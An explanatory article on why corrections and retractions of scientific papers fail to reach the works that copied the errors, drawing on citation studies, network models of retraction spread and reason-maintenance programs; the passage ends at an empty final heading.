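# Why corrections fail to catch up with errors once they spread through citations

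## Errors, corrections and the links between them

A citation is a reference from one published work to another. Researchers cite earlier work to credit it and to let readers check where a claim came from, though readers who trust the citing author have little reason to check. When a published claim turns out to be wrong, the journal can attach a correction to the original paper or retract it, but neither step changes any later works that already include the claim. These may include reviews, textbooks and medical guidelines, and people who never saw the original may have taken the claim from them.

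In 1990 Pfeifer and Snodgrass traced 82 retracted medical papers and counted 733 citations made after the retractions, as Shepperd and Yousefi (2023) recount in *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science*. Retraction reduced citations by about 35%, so the papers still drew roughly two thirds of the citations they would otherwise have received.

### One claim and its copies

In an invented example, researchers at a hospital give 60 people with migraine either capsules of a plant extract or a placebo for twelve weeks. They report in a journal that the people on the extract had 40% fewer days with migraine. Their paper includes the dose, the number of patients who dropped out, a table of results and a paragraph acknowledging that the trial was small and that all the patients came from one clinic. Nobody has noticed that a spreadsheet error swapped the group labels of a dozen patients.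 With the correct labels, the difference between the groups disappears.

A year later another team reviews all nine trials of the extract. The reviewers copy the size of the effect and the number of patients into one row of a table, with a reference to the paper. They don't copy the information about dropouts or the paragraph on weaknesses. Then they average the nine results and conclude that the extract "probably" reduces migraine.

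A volunteer editor of an online encyclopedia reads the review, picks the most striking number from its table, and writes that clinical trials have found reductions of "up to 40%". The entry omits the number of patients, the word "probably" and the reference to the paper. The missing reference matters most later on, because the footnote takes readers to the review rather than the paper.

Next, a journalist writing about herbal remedies reads the encyclopedia article. The journalist reports that the extract cuts migraines by 40%, "according to studies", dropping "up to" and giving no references. Finally, someone asks a chatbot whether the extract helps with migraine, and the answer includes the 40% figure in a fluent, confident sentence, perhaps with a link to the encyclopedia.

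Nobody here did anything outrageous. People passed on the number at every step, but along the way they left out the information a reader would need to judge or trace it.

Now the hospital researchers find the slip and the journal retracts the paper. Retractions typically come about 2.4 years after publication, Wen (2026) reports in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, a Chinese news article on slow corrections by journals. Anyone who opens the paper on the journal's site will see the retraction notice. The reviewers could also find it if they rechecked their reference list. But the encyclopedia article cites only the review, which nobody has retracted, and the news story has no references to check.

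### Three kinds of notice

A retraction is a publisher's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published work. The reason may be misconduct or an honest mistake, according to *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a set of recommended practices from NISO, the US body that writes standards for publishers and libraries. A retraction is therefore not in itself a finding of fraud, and it does not always mean that the results are wrong. Journals also retract for plagiarism, as Shepperd and Yousefi point out, and a plagiarised result may be sound.

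A retracted paper normally stays online. NISO, whose recommendations are all voluntary, advises removing the text only in rare cases, such as a court order or a risk to someone's privacy. Otherwise it asks the publisher to put "RETRACTED:" in front of the title, watermark the PDF, and publish a separate, free-to-read retraction notice, with the notice and the paper linked to each other. In its guidance *Scientific Misconduct*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) also says the notice should appear in the journal's table of contents with the original title in its heading, so that indexing services pick it up.

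According to the Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature*, authors, editors, publishers, lawyers or officials of the institution where the work took place can start a retraction. Ideally the authors request it and agree on its wording, but they often disagree. The council reprints a 2010 notice from *Cancer Research* in which five of seven authors backed the retraction, one objected, and nobody could find the seventh.

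An expression of concern is a publisher's notice, usually issued by an editor, that a work is in doubt, without a decision to withdraw it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines many journals follow, recommends one when the concerns are credible enough to warn readers but the editor lacks the information to choose between a correction and a retraction, or when settling the matter will take several months. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* describes the possible outcomes. The editor may find that the paper needs no change, publish a correction or retraction, or fail to resolve the doubt, in which case the notice can stay on the paper permanently.

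In the editors' narrow sense, a correction (also called an erratum or corrigendum) repairs part of a paper that readers can otherwise rely on. ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control* asks the journal to publish a notice detailing the changes, post a new version of the article, and keep the old versions, marked so that readers know a newer one exists. A correction is enough if the paper's conclusion still holds. If the spreadsheet slip had turned a true 37% into a reported 40%, the paper would have needed only a correction, even though its numbers would have been wrong throughout. Because the slip produced an effect that didn't exist, the paper needs a retraction. If the error was honest, the journal can retract the paper and republish a repaired version after fresh review.

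Many errors are minor. In November 2026 the US National Academies postponed a report on corrections and retractions by five days because some of its references gave the wrong first names for authors. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), the cited works were real and supported the text, so staff corrected the names.

Journals don't always use these labels consistently. The Council of Science Editors warns that some journals label a retraction an "erratum" or "withdrawal", which is another reason readers may miss it. In everyday use, "correction" also covers any attempt to put an error right, including a retraction. This wider sense is the useful one for asking why corrections fail.

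### Direct and indirect citation

The reviewers in the migraine case cited the paper directly, listing its title in their references. The encyclopedia editor cited it indirectly. An indirect citation repeats a claim from a work that cites the original, but does not cite the original itself. Citation databases are built from reference lists, so a search for works that cite the retracted paper will find the review in seconds but will never find the encyclopedia article. To connect the article to the paper, somebody has to read the article, then the review, and notice that the 40% came from one particular row.

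*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) describes a case study that followed one retracted paper through two generations of citations. The study began with 35 papers that had described the retracted paper's methods or results after its retraction. Another 161 papers cited those 35, and 23 of the 161 (about one in seven) relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. A single case can't establish a general rate, but it shows that retracted information can spread through intermediate papers to work that doesn't cite the original.

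Even a direct citation can leave readers unaware that the cited paper was retracted. Hsiao and Schneider studied citation contexts, the text around a citation that shows what the citing author took from the work. They collected 13,252 contexts, each a sentence or table cell, from biomedical articles published after the cited paper's retraction. Only 722 of them (5.4%) mentioned the retraction.

Not every citation spreads the error, though. An author may cite a paper to show familiarity with a field or to return a favour. Shepperd and Yousefi expect most problems to arise where authors cite a paper to support an argument or take data from it. The migraine reviewers included the trial's result in their average, so its retraction affects that average. It would not have done so if they had mentioned the trial only in their opening paragraph.

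### What a correction has to do

A correction succeeds only if five things happen.

1. Someone has to issue it. This can fail at the outset: for papers more than about ten years old, ICMJE allows that an editor may reasonably decide a correction isn't warranted. Where a journal does act, the National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* suggests that editors assess a concern within 4 weeks, publish at least an interim notice or be settling the decision by week 12, and resolve most cases by week 25.
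2. The notice has to reach the people who rely on the error. NISO asks publishers to alert the databases that carry the paper and, where feasible, those responsible for works that lean heavily on it, such as a review that includes its data. Publishers do not always know where the copies are. Shepperd and Yousefi found that notices fail to spread to every version of a paper, including copies in open archives outside the publisher's control.
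3. Those people have to believe it. The migraine reviewers might think the journal overreacted. They might also accept the notice and go on reasoning as if the extract worked.
4. They have to repair their own work. Here that means recalculating the average from eight trials and publishing the result. NISO leaves this decision with whoever is responsible for the dependent work. COPE's current criteria go further and count a review whose conclusions rest on retracted content as a candidate for retraction itself, as Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises them.
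5. The repair has to reach whatever others built on that work. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, holds that publishers of reviews must tell readers when an included study is retracted and explain what it does to the review. That helps people who open the review afterwards. The encyclopedia editor read it last year.

The fifth step repeats the second, third and fourth one link further along the chain, so a correction can be likely to succeed at each step and still be unlikely to reach the end of a short chain. Suppose each step succeeds 80% of the time. The chance that the journal issues the notice and the reviewers receive it, believe it and repair their review is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Correcting the encyclopedia article takes three more steps, which lowers the chance to 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Correcting the news story takes another three, which lowers it to 0.8¹⁰,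 or about 11%. This calculation is crude because it treats the steps as independent and ignores shortcuts, such as an encyclopedia editor hearing about the retraction directly.

Finding out which steps fail most often requires several kinds of evidence, because no single kind covers all five. Citation records show only the combined result of several steps. If someone cites the migraine paper after its retraction without mentioning the retraction, the record doesn't show whether they never heard about it or heard and disagreed. A randomised trial comes closer to separating these cases, because the experimenters notify authors chosen at random and compare what they do with what the other authors do. In a laboratory experiment everyone reads the correction, so the experiment isolates whether they believe it.

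Further down the chain, recalculating a review shows how much a retracted trial had distorted the conclusion that others went on to use. Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles, so researchers can date a correction there precisely. Formal models add no observations, but researchers can use them to work out how the steps combine, with better assumptions than four in five for every step.

### Where an AI system can hold a falsehood

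The chatbot at the end of the chain differs from the other links, because the 40% figure can be in either of two places.

The first is the model itself. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The predictions depend on the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, which are set during training. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more likely. If that text included the encyclopedia sentence, the news story and a few hundred web pages that copied them, the trained model will tend to produce "40%" when asked about the extract.

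The reviewers' table had a row for the migraine claim, but the model has no such row and no reference attached to the claim. The weights that produce this answer also help produce many unrelated ones.

The second place is a document outside the model. Many chatbots can look up documents in response to a question and give them to the model to answer from, a process called retrieval. If the search returns the encyclopedia article, the model receives the 40% figure even if the extract wasn't in its training data.

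Errors in documents and errors in a model's weights need different fixes. A bad document needs an edit, a warning or removal from the search results. Once the search tool has picked up the change, the same model can give the next person a better answer. But correcting an encyclopedia article today doesn't change the weights of a model trained on last year's copy. The developer has to make a small targeted edit to the weights, train the model further, or wait and train the next model on better text. Neither fix replaces the other, because a model with sound weights can still repeat a false page, and a chatbot that answers without searching never sees a corrected page.

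A chatbot can also create a falsehood, for instance by citing a paper that does not exist. In that case, a publisher has no original to retract.

Even the ordinary migraine case causes problems for retrieval. Suppose the search tool discards every document that carries a retraction signal, which is machine-readable data marking the document as retracted. The tool would discard the hospital's paper but keep the encyclopedia article, which has no such signal, and so pass along the 40% figure.

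## Formal models of how errors and corrections spread

The four-in-five calculation modelled a correction passing down a single chain of works. Researchers, editors and journalists also talk to one another, so a person may hear a claim from one colleague and its retraction from another, or never hear the retraction. LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor (2021) built a computer model of this in *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks*. False beliefs can survive in the model even though anyone who hears about the retraction from someone else believes it at once.

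### A false belief and its retraction on a network

The model is a network of people in which two people can talk only if a link joins them. Neutral people have heard nothing about the claim, people in the false state have heard it and believe it, and people in the retracted state know it is wrong. At the start, one person holds the false belief and nearly everyone else is neutral. One person learns of the retraction, either straight away or after a delay.

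At each time step the program picks a person at random, picks one of that person's neighbours at random, and applies these rules:

- If one of them is neutral and the other holds the false belief, the neutral person adopts it.
- If one holds the false belief and the other knows about the retraction, the believer moves to the retracted state.
- If one is neutral and the other knows about the retraction, nothing happens.

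In this model, people move only from neutral to false and from false to retracted, so they never go back or learn of the retraction before the finding. LaCroix and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in conversation try to say what is relevant. A new finding interests almost anyone in the field, but its retraction interests mainly the people who believed it.

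This gives the error a large advantage. In a group of 100 people who can all talk to each other, 98 of the possible pairs at the start join the believer to a neutral person, and only one joins the believer to the person with the retraction. The error is therefore 98 times as likely to spread next as to be corrected. In the simulations, the error reached an average peak of 40% of the people in a group of ten and 90% in a group of 1,000.

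If people never stop sharing what they have learned, and a path of links connects everyone, the error eventually dies out. Each believer will at some point meet someone who knows about the retraction. LaCroix and colleagues prove that the model cannot reach a stable state while anyone still holds the false belief.

But people lose interest in old news. When the modellers limited how many steps each person could keep sharing a piece of news after hearing it, some false beliefs became permanent. In a group of 100, a limit of 400 steps changed little. With 300 or 200 steps, some people learned of the retraction and others kept the false belief for good. With 100 or 75, only the error spread. With 25, neither the error nor the retraction spread far.

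Rough arithmetic explains the pattern. Each person takes part in 2% of the conversations, so someone who shares news for 25 steps averages only half a conversation in that time. The error spreads only if each believer averages more than one conversation while sharing it, and 75 steps gives an average of one and a half. The retraction must be shared for longer than that because it can spread only through conversations with people who believe the error, and there are few of them early on.

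The people left with the false belief still hold it because everyone who could have corrected them had stopped talking about the claim before they met, not because they are stubborn.

### Late retractions

A short sharing time also produces the model's oddest result: a late retraction can leave fewer people in error than a prompt one. If people share news for 200 steps, someone who learns of the retraction has about four conversations in which to mention it. If the retraction comes out with the error, most of those conversations are with neutral people, and the first person to learn of it corrects only about 0.4 people on average. If it comes out once everybody believes the error, the four conversations correct between three and four people, each of whom can correct others. In the simulations, longer delays left fewer people with the false belief at the end.

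That result only reflects beliefs at the end of the run. A delay generally means that more people hold the false belief at some point, and that they hold it for longer. A patient who took a useless migraine extract for two years before hearing the truth would count as a success. LaCroix and colleagues offer the benefit of delay as a hypothesis for others to test.

The benefit of delay depends entirely on the rule that neutral people ignore retractions. If they instead remembered a retraction and never adopted the false belief after hearing it, anyone who knew about the retraction could pass it on to anyone who hadn't heard it, whatever that person believed. The retraction would spread just as far whenever it came out, but an early one would reach some people before the error did, so delay could only do harm.

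The rule is plausible for word of mouth, since few people would tell a colleague about the retraction of a paper the colleague has never heard of. In *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) found that highly cited papers lost more citations after retraction, which fits the broader idea that well-known errors are easier to correct. The rule is much less plausible for a label on the paper itself, because "RETRACTED:" in front of a title warns first-time readers who have no belief about the paper yet. LaCroix and colleagues accept that some retractions also interest people in their own right. Many people may first hear of a paper through a fraud scandal. The case for delay therefore doesn't apply to labels and alerts, which work best when they are early.

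### Who issues the retraction

LaCroix and colleagues tested whether the source of a retraction matters by moving from groups where everyone can talk to everyone to networks of mostly local links with a few long-distance ones. They gave the retraction either to the person who had started the error or to someone chosen at random. Fewer people ended up with the false belief when the same person issued both, because the retraction then started among the people who had heard the error first and followed it along the same links. A retraction from elsewhere started among neutral people, who might stop sharing it before they met a believer.

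The modellers found the same advantage in networks where a few people have very many links. There they compared a retraction by the network's well-connected founder, who had introduced the error, with one by the last person to join. This comparison can't separate the benefit of being the original source from the benefit of having many links.

Corrections from outside the group that produced an error are even less effective when the community is extremely divided. In one set of runs, a typical network would have two groups of 50, with about 490 links inside each group and only ten between them. When the retraction began in the group that had not produced the error, few people in that group believed the error, and the retraction had few links through which to reach the believers in the other group. The effect did not appear when the division was less extreme, and the modellers say they are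 unsure why.

They conclude that the journal that published a false result should announce the refutation to its own readers, even if that refutation appeared in another journal. They acknowledge that their agents have no partial beliefs, no biases and no reputations to protect, whereas some real scientists go on citing their own retracted papers. The model also has no journal or search engine that reaches everyone at once. If one were added and never stopped announcing the retraction, every error would eventually die out, as in the earlier result.

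### A notice in a tree of 155 papers

In the network model, a link that carried the error can later carry the retraction, because neighbours keep meeting. A branching tree fits citations better, since a reader may not return to a source. The encyclopedia editor in the migraine example read the review once and has no particular reason to go back to it.

In a hypothetical example, five papers cite a flawed paper, five more cite each of those, and another five cite each of those, for a total of 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 papers. The journal then retracts the original. The retraction notice passes along each citation with probability *p*, and authors who never receive it cannot pass it on. On average, it reaches 5*p* papers in the first generation, (5*p*)² in the second and (5*p*)³ in the third. If *p* is 0.5, the notice reaches about 24 papers, or 16%.

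| Chance of crossing each link | First generation (5 papers) | Second (25) | Third (125) | Total (155) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 (0.8%) |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (2%) |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 | 24.4 (16%) |
| 0.8 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 84 (54%) |
| 0.95 | 4.8 | 22.6 | 107.2 | 134.5 (87%) |

The number of papers grows fivefold with each generation, but the number that receive the notice grows on average by a factor of only 5*p*, where *p* is the probability that the notice passes along each link. If *p* is 0.2, the notice reaches an average of one paper in each generation, however many papers there are. Reaching half of the 155 papers requires a *p* of about 0.78, and reaching 90% requires about 0.96. If *p* is 0.5, about 131 papers miss the notice, and 109 of them are in the last generation, where authors are least likely to know that the original exists. At that probability,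 there is also a 1 in 32 chance that all five of the first links fail and no paper receives the notice.

One study hints at realistic values of *p*. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers in that study flagged 88 articles that cited retracted papers and emailed the articles' authors. They got 44 responses, and 11 authors took corrective action. If every author who responds passes the notice on, *p* is 0.5. If authors pass it on only by correcting their own article, *p* is 0.125, and the notice reaches about one paper in the whole tree.

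Real citation trees can have many more branches. One retracted paper on a medical nutrition intervention had 148 direct citations and 2,542 second-generation ones, according to infoDOCKET's *Retracted scientific paper persists in new citations, study finds* (2021). A paper in a real tree may also cite two affected works, which gives it two chances to receive the notice. And many papers in a real tree need no correction, as in the two-generation case that Hsiao and Schneider describe.

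The tree does show how much a publisher could gain by skipping the intermediate links. If the publisher sent one letter for each of the 155 papers, directly to its authors, and each letter had the same 0.5 chance of getting through, the correction would reach about 78 papers instead of 24. To do that, the publisher would need a dependency record, which lists the sources each claim rests on, to trace everything built on a withdrawn source.

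### Programs that remember reasons

Artificial intelligence researchers have had programs that keep such records since the 1970s. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) explains how one of them, Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system, works. The program stores beliefs with the reasons for them. Each reason has a conclusion, a list of things that must be believed for it to apply, and a list of things that must not be believed.

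For the migraine extract, the entries might look like this:

| Conclusion | Must be believed | Must not be believed |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital trial is sound | The journal published it | The journal has retracted it |
| The extract probably reduces migraine (the review) | All nine trials are sound | |
| It cuts migraine by up to 40% (the encyclopedia) | The hospital trial is sound | |
| It cuts migraine by 40% (the news story) | The encyclopedia is right | |

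When someone enters the retraction, the first reason stops applying and the program withdraws its belief in the trial. It then withdraws the other three conclusions, because each has lost its only reason. If the reviewers had also recorded that the eight remaining trials support the review's conclusion without the ninth, the program would keep it.

The program also handles circular support. If an encyclopedia editor later cites the news story for the 40% figure, the figure will seem sourced to a casual reader, even though the journalist got it from the encyclopedia. The program keeps a belief only if a non-circular argument leads to it from a starting point, so it would still drop the figure.

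If none of the reasons has a "must not" condition, the time for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs, and usually far more slowly. With such conditions, it can grow exponentially. A more basic limit is that the program cannot interpret the beliefs it stores, so it cannot find the link between the encyclopedia and the trial unless someone enters it.

People mostly don't store these links either. Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), argued that they shouldn't try. Memory is limited, and keeping every reason would "clutter one's mind with a lot of unimportant matters" (quoted in Millgram, *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, 1991). Harman also relied on experiments in which people kept a belief after losing the evidence for it. If rational people had to drop every belief whose original justification they had forgotten, they would lose most of what they know. Harman therefore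 held that people may keep a belief until they come to think their reasons for it were bad.

In the network model, people keep a false belief because the retraction never reaches them. Harman's account adds a second way for an error to survive without anyone being biased. A person can hear about the retraction, accept it, and still keep the false belief because they have forgotten where it came from. For example, someone who remembers only that the extract works won't connect that belief with the news that a journal has retracted a hospital's trial.

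Keeping the belief may even be reasonable. Feldman (1989), in a review of the book, objected that people who forget their original justification for a belief often acquire a new one. Feldman no longer knew why he had first believed that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were usually right and that nobody had corrected him lately. The migraine reader has much the same justification for believing facts picked up from encyclopedias. The retraction does not affect that justification, even though the belief it supports is false.

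Harman's argument concerns human memory and is much weaker when applied to written or electronic records. Millgram points out that a computer can easily follow pointers from a deleted belief to the beliefs it supported, and delete those too if they have no other support. Doyle adds that a useful program need not reason the way people do, and that people might prefer one that reasons differently if it gets better results.

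The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors raised a more practical objection, which Doyle quotes: keeping track of sources takes a lot of effort, and people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle replies that Gärdenfors never worked out how much effort it takes. Gärdenfors may well be right about a single person's memory. But in a literature that millions of people share, one record can serve everybody, and withdrawals are no longer rare. Huang and colleagues report that publishers had retracted more than 60,000 papers by January 2025. In 2020, when the count was about 23,000, Fu and Schneider estimated in *Towards Knowledge Maintenance in Scientific Digital Libraries with the Keystone Framework* that over 800,000 articles directly cited a retracted paper.

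### What a citation graph leaves out

The citation graph, which has a point for every paper and an arrow for every citation, is the closest thing science has to a dependency record. It shows which paper cites which, and publication dates show the order. It doesn't show which claim the citing authors used, whether their own finding would hold without it, or how several sources work together. For example, the result of a review that averages nine trials depends on all nine, but an author who cites four papers for the same background fact could lose one without much harm.

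Fu and Schneider propose recording the missing information. They call a statement in a paper a keystone if its unreliability would threaten the argument for one of the paper's main findings, and they look for the citations that support such statements. They also note whether each citation appears alone or in a group, and whether the cited work establishes the point itself or repeats it from another source.

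They tried this on a faulty piece of chemistry software. Chemists used a published protocol to predict a molecule's nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) scan, and identified unknown compounds by finding the prediction that best matched a real scan. In 2019 other researchers reported that one of the protocol's scripts gave different answers on different operating systems, because the systems sorted files in different orders. They named ten articles as affected, whose citations would all look the same in a citation graph.

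Fu and Schneider read the articles and concluded that the fault did not affect six of them. Three of the six cited the protocol for a curve-fitting step that it had taken from another source. Two used an earlier stage that did not contain the fault, and one mentioned the protocol only in its introduction. The other four articles used the protocol to calculate the predictions their findings depended on. Even those four might be correct, because the fault mattered only if the authors had run the supplied script on an affected operating system, and they didn't report which system they used. A complete dependency record would have needed to include the operating system.

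Ten articles are too few to give a general rate, and one chemist made the judgements. But the case suggests that treating every citing paper as suspect would produce many false alarms, and the problem gets worse with each further citation step. Huang and colleagues followed citations up to six steps from retracted papers in a dataset of 210 million publications. They measured "harm" as a shortfall in citations, which doesn't show that a paper six steps away repeats the original error or even discusses the same subject.

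Recording dependencies by hand would be slow. According to a figure cited by Fu and Schneider, a curator with a doctorate takes 10 to 20 minutes to map one article's claims and evidence in a related scheme. At that rate, one person would need roughly 70 to 150 working years to map the 800,000 articles that directly cite retracted work. A large publisher or a government could pay for that, but it would leave out the articles that depend on retracted work only indirectly, through other citations.

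Software could do some of the sorting. Fu, Schneider and Blake (2021), in *Finding Keystone Citations for Constructing Validity Chains among Research Papers*, adapted existing text classifiers to pick out keystone citations. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing unreliability propagation in scientific digital libraries*, ranked three goals for such tools. The most important is to catch every paper whose main contribution has become unreliable, the second is to give reasons, and the third is to clear every paper that is safe. Machine learning performed best of the three approaches they compared, but a keyword method gave more concrete reasons, which could help an editor persuade an author to correct a paper. They plan an alert system that leaves the final decision to people.

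## Citation records: what happens after a retraction

An alert system of that kind would have many papers to check. In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) counted 103,349 biomedical papers from 2000 to 2023 that cite a paper retracted in an earlier year, about 0.5% of the biomedical papers in an open citation database.

The total doesn't show whether retraction reduces citations, because without it there might have been three times as many citing papers, or just as many. To find out, researchers have to compare retracted papers with similar ones that weren't retracted. The total also doesn't show whether the citing authors knew about the retraction. Somebody has to read what they wrote, since some may have been warning readers about the retracted paper.

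### Why a before-and-after count misleads

*Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* covers 408 retracted papers with 5,693 citations, 47.2% of which came at least a year after the retraction. That share depends heavily on how long each paper was in print before and after its retraction, so it can't show on its own whether retraction reduces citations. If a journal retracts a paper after six months, most of the citations may come afterwards even if the retraction prevents 90% of later citations. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports that authors went on citing 462 of 515 retracted papers (89.7%). Without a comparison group, that figure doesn't show how many citations the retractions prevented.

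Comparing citations per year is better, but it still doesn't account for a paper's age. Citations to a typical paper peak within the first few years and decline after five to ten, as Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022) explain in *Self-correction in science*. A retraction during the decline therefore appears to have caused a fall that would have happened anyway, and one during the rise may seem to have attracted citations.

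Kühberger and colleagues matched retracted papers from the medical database PubMed with unretracted papers from the same journals and years. Each group had more than 3,000 papers, and they counted citations for up to five years before and after the retraction.

| Average citations per year | Before the retraction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| All retracted papers | 4.85 | 1.93 |
| Their matched papers | 3.88 | 4.73 |
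| Retracted within two years of publication | 0.62 | 1.53 |
| Their matched papers | 0.57 | 5.09 |
| Retracted later | 5.46 | 2.15 |
| Their matched papers | 4.40 | 4.50 |

Citations to the papers retracted within two years more than doubled after the retraction, but citations to the matched papers rose ninefold. Without that comparison, retraction would appear to have increased citations.

Kühberger and colleagues estimate the overall loss of citations at about 60%. That is probably a little low, because the retracted papers started with more citations than the matched ones. If their citations had grown in the same proportion as those of the matched papers, they would have received about 5.9 a year instead of 1.93, a loss of 67%.

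Other large comparisons have found similar results. Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012), in *Governing Knowledge in the Scientific Community*, found an "immediate, severe, and long-lived decline" in citations. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), their sample was 677 biomedical retractions from 1972 to 2006, with neighbouring papers as controls. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 retracted papers with controls from the same journal and year. The retracted papers drew about 1.3 times as many citations as the controls in each of the five years before retraction, 0.66 times as many in the year after it, and 0.47 times as many a year later. Relative to the ratio before retraction, that is a loss of about half after one year and nearly two thirds after two. Pfeifer and Snodgrass found a loss of only 35% in 1990, so retractions may have become more effective since then.

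### How quickly citations fall

Yearly counts are too coarse to show whether citations drop at once or decline gradually. Fairhurst, Torgerson and Mott (2018), in *Assessing the impact of retraction on the citation of randomized controlled trial reports*, used monthly counts in an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before an event and checks whether the later months depart from it. They found 387 retracted reports of randomised trials and analysed the 218 with two years of data on each side of the retraction.

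In the first month after retraction, citations were 22.9% below the trend, with a margin of error from 4% to 38%. They then fell by a further 1.9% a month, relative to the trend, for two years. Some of this slowness is expected, because articles already in press when the notice appeared were still coming out. Citations to matched, unretracted trials showed no significant change.

Fairhurst and colleagues calculate a shortfall of 45.7% after a year by adding the first drop and twelve monthly falls. In the type of regression they used, the falls should compound instead, giving about 39% after one year and 51% after two. Both one-year figures are smaller than the 65–69% they quote from Furman's team and another study.

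The average also combines two different patterns. Yoshitaka Fujii and Joachim Boldt, two anaesthesia researchers whose frauds made the news, were responsible for 154 of the 218 reports. Citations to their papers fell immediately by about 48%, with no significant change in trend afterwards. Citations to the other 64 reports, which were more ordinary retractions, did not drop significantly at first but then declined by 1.8% a month, which compounds to about 35% after two years.

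### Studies that find little effect

One recent study found that retractions and other notices had almost no effect on citation rates. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes a preprint by Hugo Studd and three colleagues about 172 papers on clinical trials by the Iranian nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi. The team had reported all 172 to the journals in 2019, alleging unethical conduct and irregular data among other problems. Journals have since retracted 23, attached expressions of concern to 38 and other notices to 41, and left 70 unmarked.

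Citations to both the marked and unmarked papers rose until 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined at a similar rate. Studd and colleagues found "little evidence" that any kind of notice made a meaningful difference.

They point to the delay as an explanation. The notices appeared five years after publication on average, which is about when citations peak, and by then the trials were probably embedded in the literature. But delay can't fully explain the result. The trials Fairhurst and colleagues found were retracted even later, after a median of 65.5 months, and citations to the ones they analysed still fell.

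The small sample may matter more, because a study with only 23 retracted papers can easily miss a moderate effect. The unmarked papers are also an awkward comparison group, because they have the same author as the marked ones. Anyone who had heard about the allegations might have avoided citing any of the 172 papers, which would make the notices look ineffective. Jodi Schneider, who was not involved in the study, told Retraction Watch that she was not convinced the result would generalise. The team thinks it would, because the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers.

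Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024), in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, also conclude that retraction was not associated with fewer citations. They studied 887 retracted papers on microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate genes. About a third of the retractions involved paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers and authorships. In a random sample, 87 retracted papers received about as many citations after retraction as 1,620 control papers did over the same period.

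Their data are less discouraging than their conclusion. The change in citations from before retraction to after it did differ significantly between the groups, and the retracted papers had lower odds of gaining citations (odds ratio 0.62). The change is the better measure because retracted papers often start out with more citations than their controls. By this measure, the study is modest evidence that retraction works.

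### Famous findings and famous retractions

The network model predicts that retraction should work better for well-known findings, because more people have a reason to pass the news on. Memon and colleagues tested this on 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015. They matched each one with unretracted papers from the same year, journal and discipline that had the same number of citations up to the retraction year. They grouped the papers by earlier citations (none, 1 to 8, 9 to 30, and more than 30) and compared citations over the next five years.

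Papers in groups with more earlier citations lost more citations in absolute terms, and every difference between groups was significant. This is a weak test, though, because a paper on course for 100 more citations can lose far more than a paper on course for one.

The proportional loss is more informative. Among papers with any earlier citations, it also grew with the number of those citations, but less clearly. Papers with more than 30 citations lost a significantly larger share than those with 1 to 8, while the middle group did not differ significantly from either. Memon and colleagues point out that this measure has the opposite bias. A paper that was due one citation and misses it has lost 100%, while a paper that was due 100 and misses 99 has lost 99%. Overall, the records moderately support the model's prediction.

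They also found more online discussion around the retractions of highly cited papers. Each additional citation before retraction was associated with about 0.2 more online mentions in the twelve months around the retraction. This supports the model's assumption that people share a retraction when it concerns something they already know about.

The Fujii and Boldt papers are a different case because their findings were not famous. They averaged about five citations each over the four years studied, against nearly 22 for the other trials. The fraud was famous, though, and citations to these papers fell by half. Publicity for a retraction seems to reduce citations even when few people know the finding.

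Media attention doesn't always reduce citations to retracted papers, however. In *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) matched 144 retracted papers that had at least four news mentions after retraction with retracted papers that had none. Citations to the papers in the news almost doubled after retraction, relative to the unmentioned papers. Heavy coverage in blogs or on X made no significant difference.

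This result is compatible with the one from Memon and colleagues, because a widely reported retracted paper can draw more citations than an obscure one and still draw far fewer than it would have without the retraction. Zheng and colleagues suspect that many of the extra citations are critical, but they did not separate critical citations from approving ones.

### How long the notice takes

The time between publication and retraction varies widely. Hsiao and Schneider found that journals had issued 55% of the retractions in PubMed within two years of publication, but in 2020 one journal retracted a paper from 1975. The delay also varies with the reason for retraction. In the sample used by Zheng and colleagues, papers retracted for mistakes had been in print for an average of 783 days, compared with 1,142 days for papers retracted for falsification and manipulation. News coverage may speed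 up retraction, since papers that received a lot of coverage beforehand were retracted sooner than similar papers with none.

Even a perfectly effective retraction can't undo earlier citations. The PubMed papers averaged 12.9 citations before the year of retraction, 2.7 during it and 6.2 afterwards. If every author had stopped citing them at the end of the retraction year, about 70% of the citations would still exist. The early retractions in Kühberger's sample seem to have worked slightly better than the later ones, with a loss of about 72% compared with 61%, by the same proportional calculation. This doesn't support the idea from the network model that waiting can help, although papers retracted early and late may differ in other ways.

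### Do the authors who still cite know?

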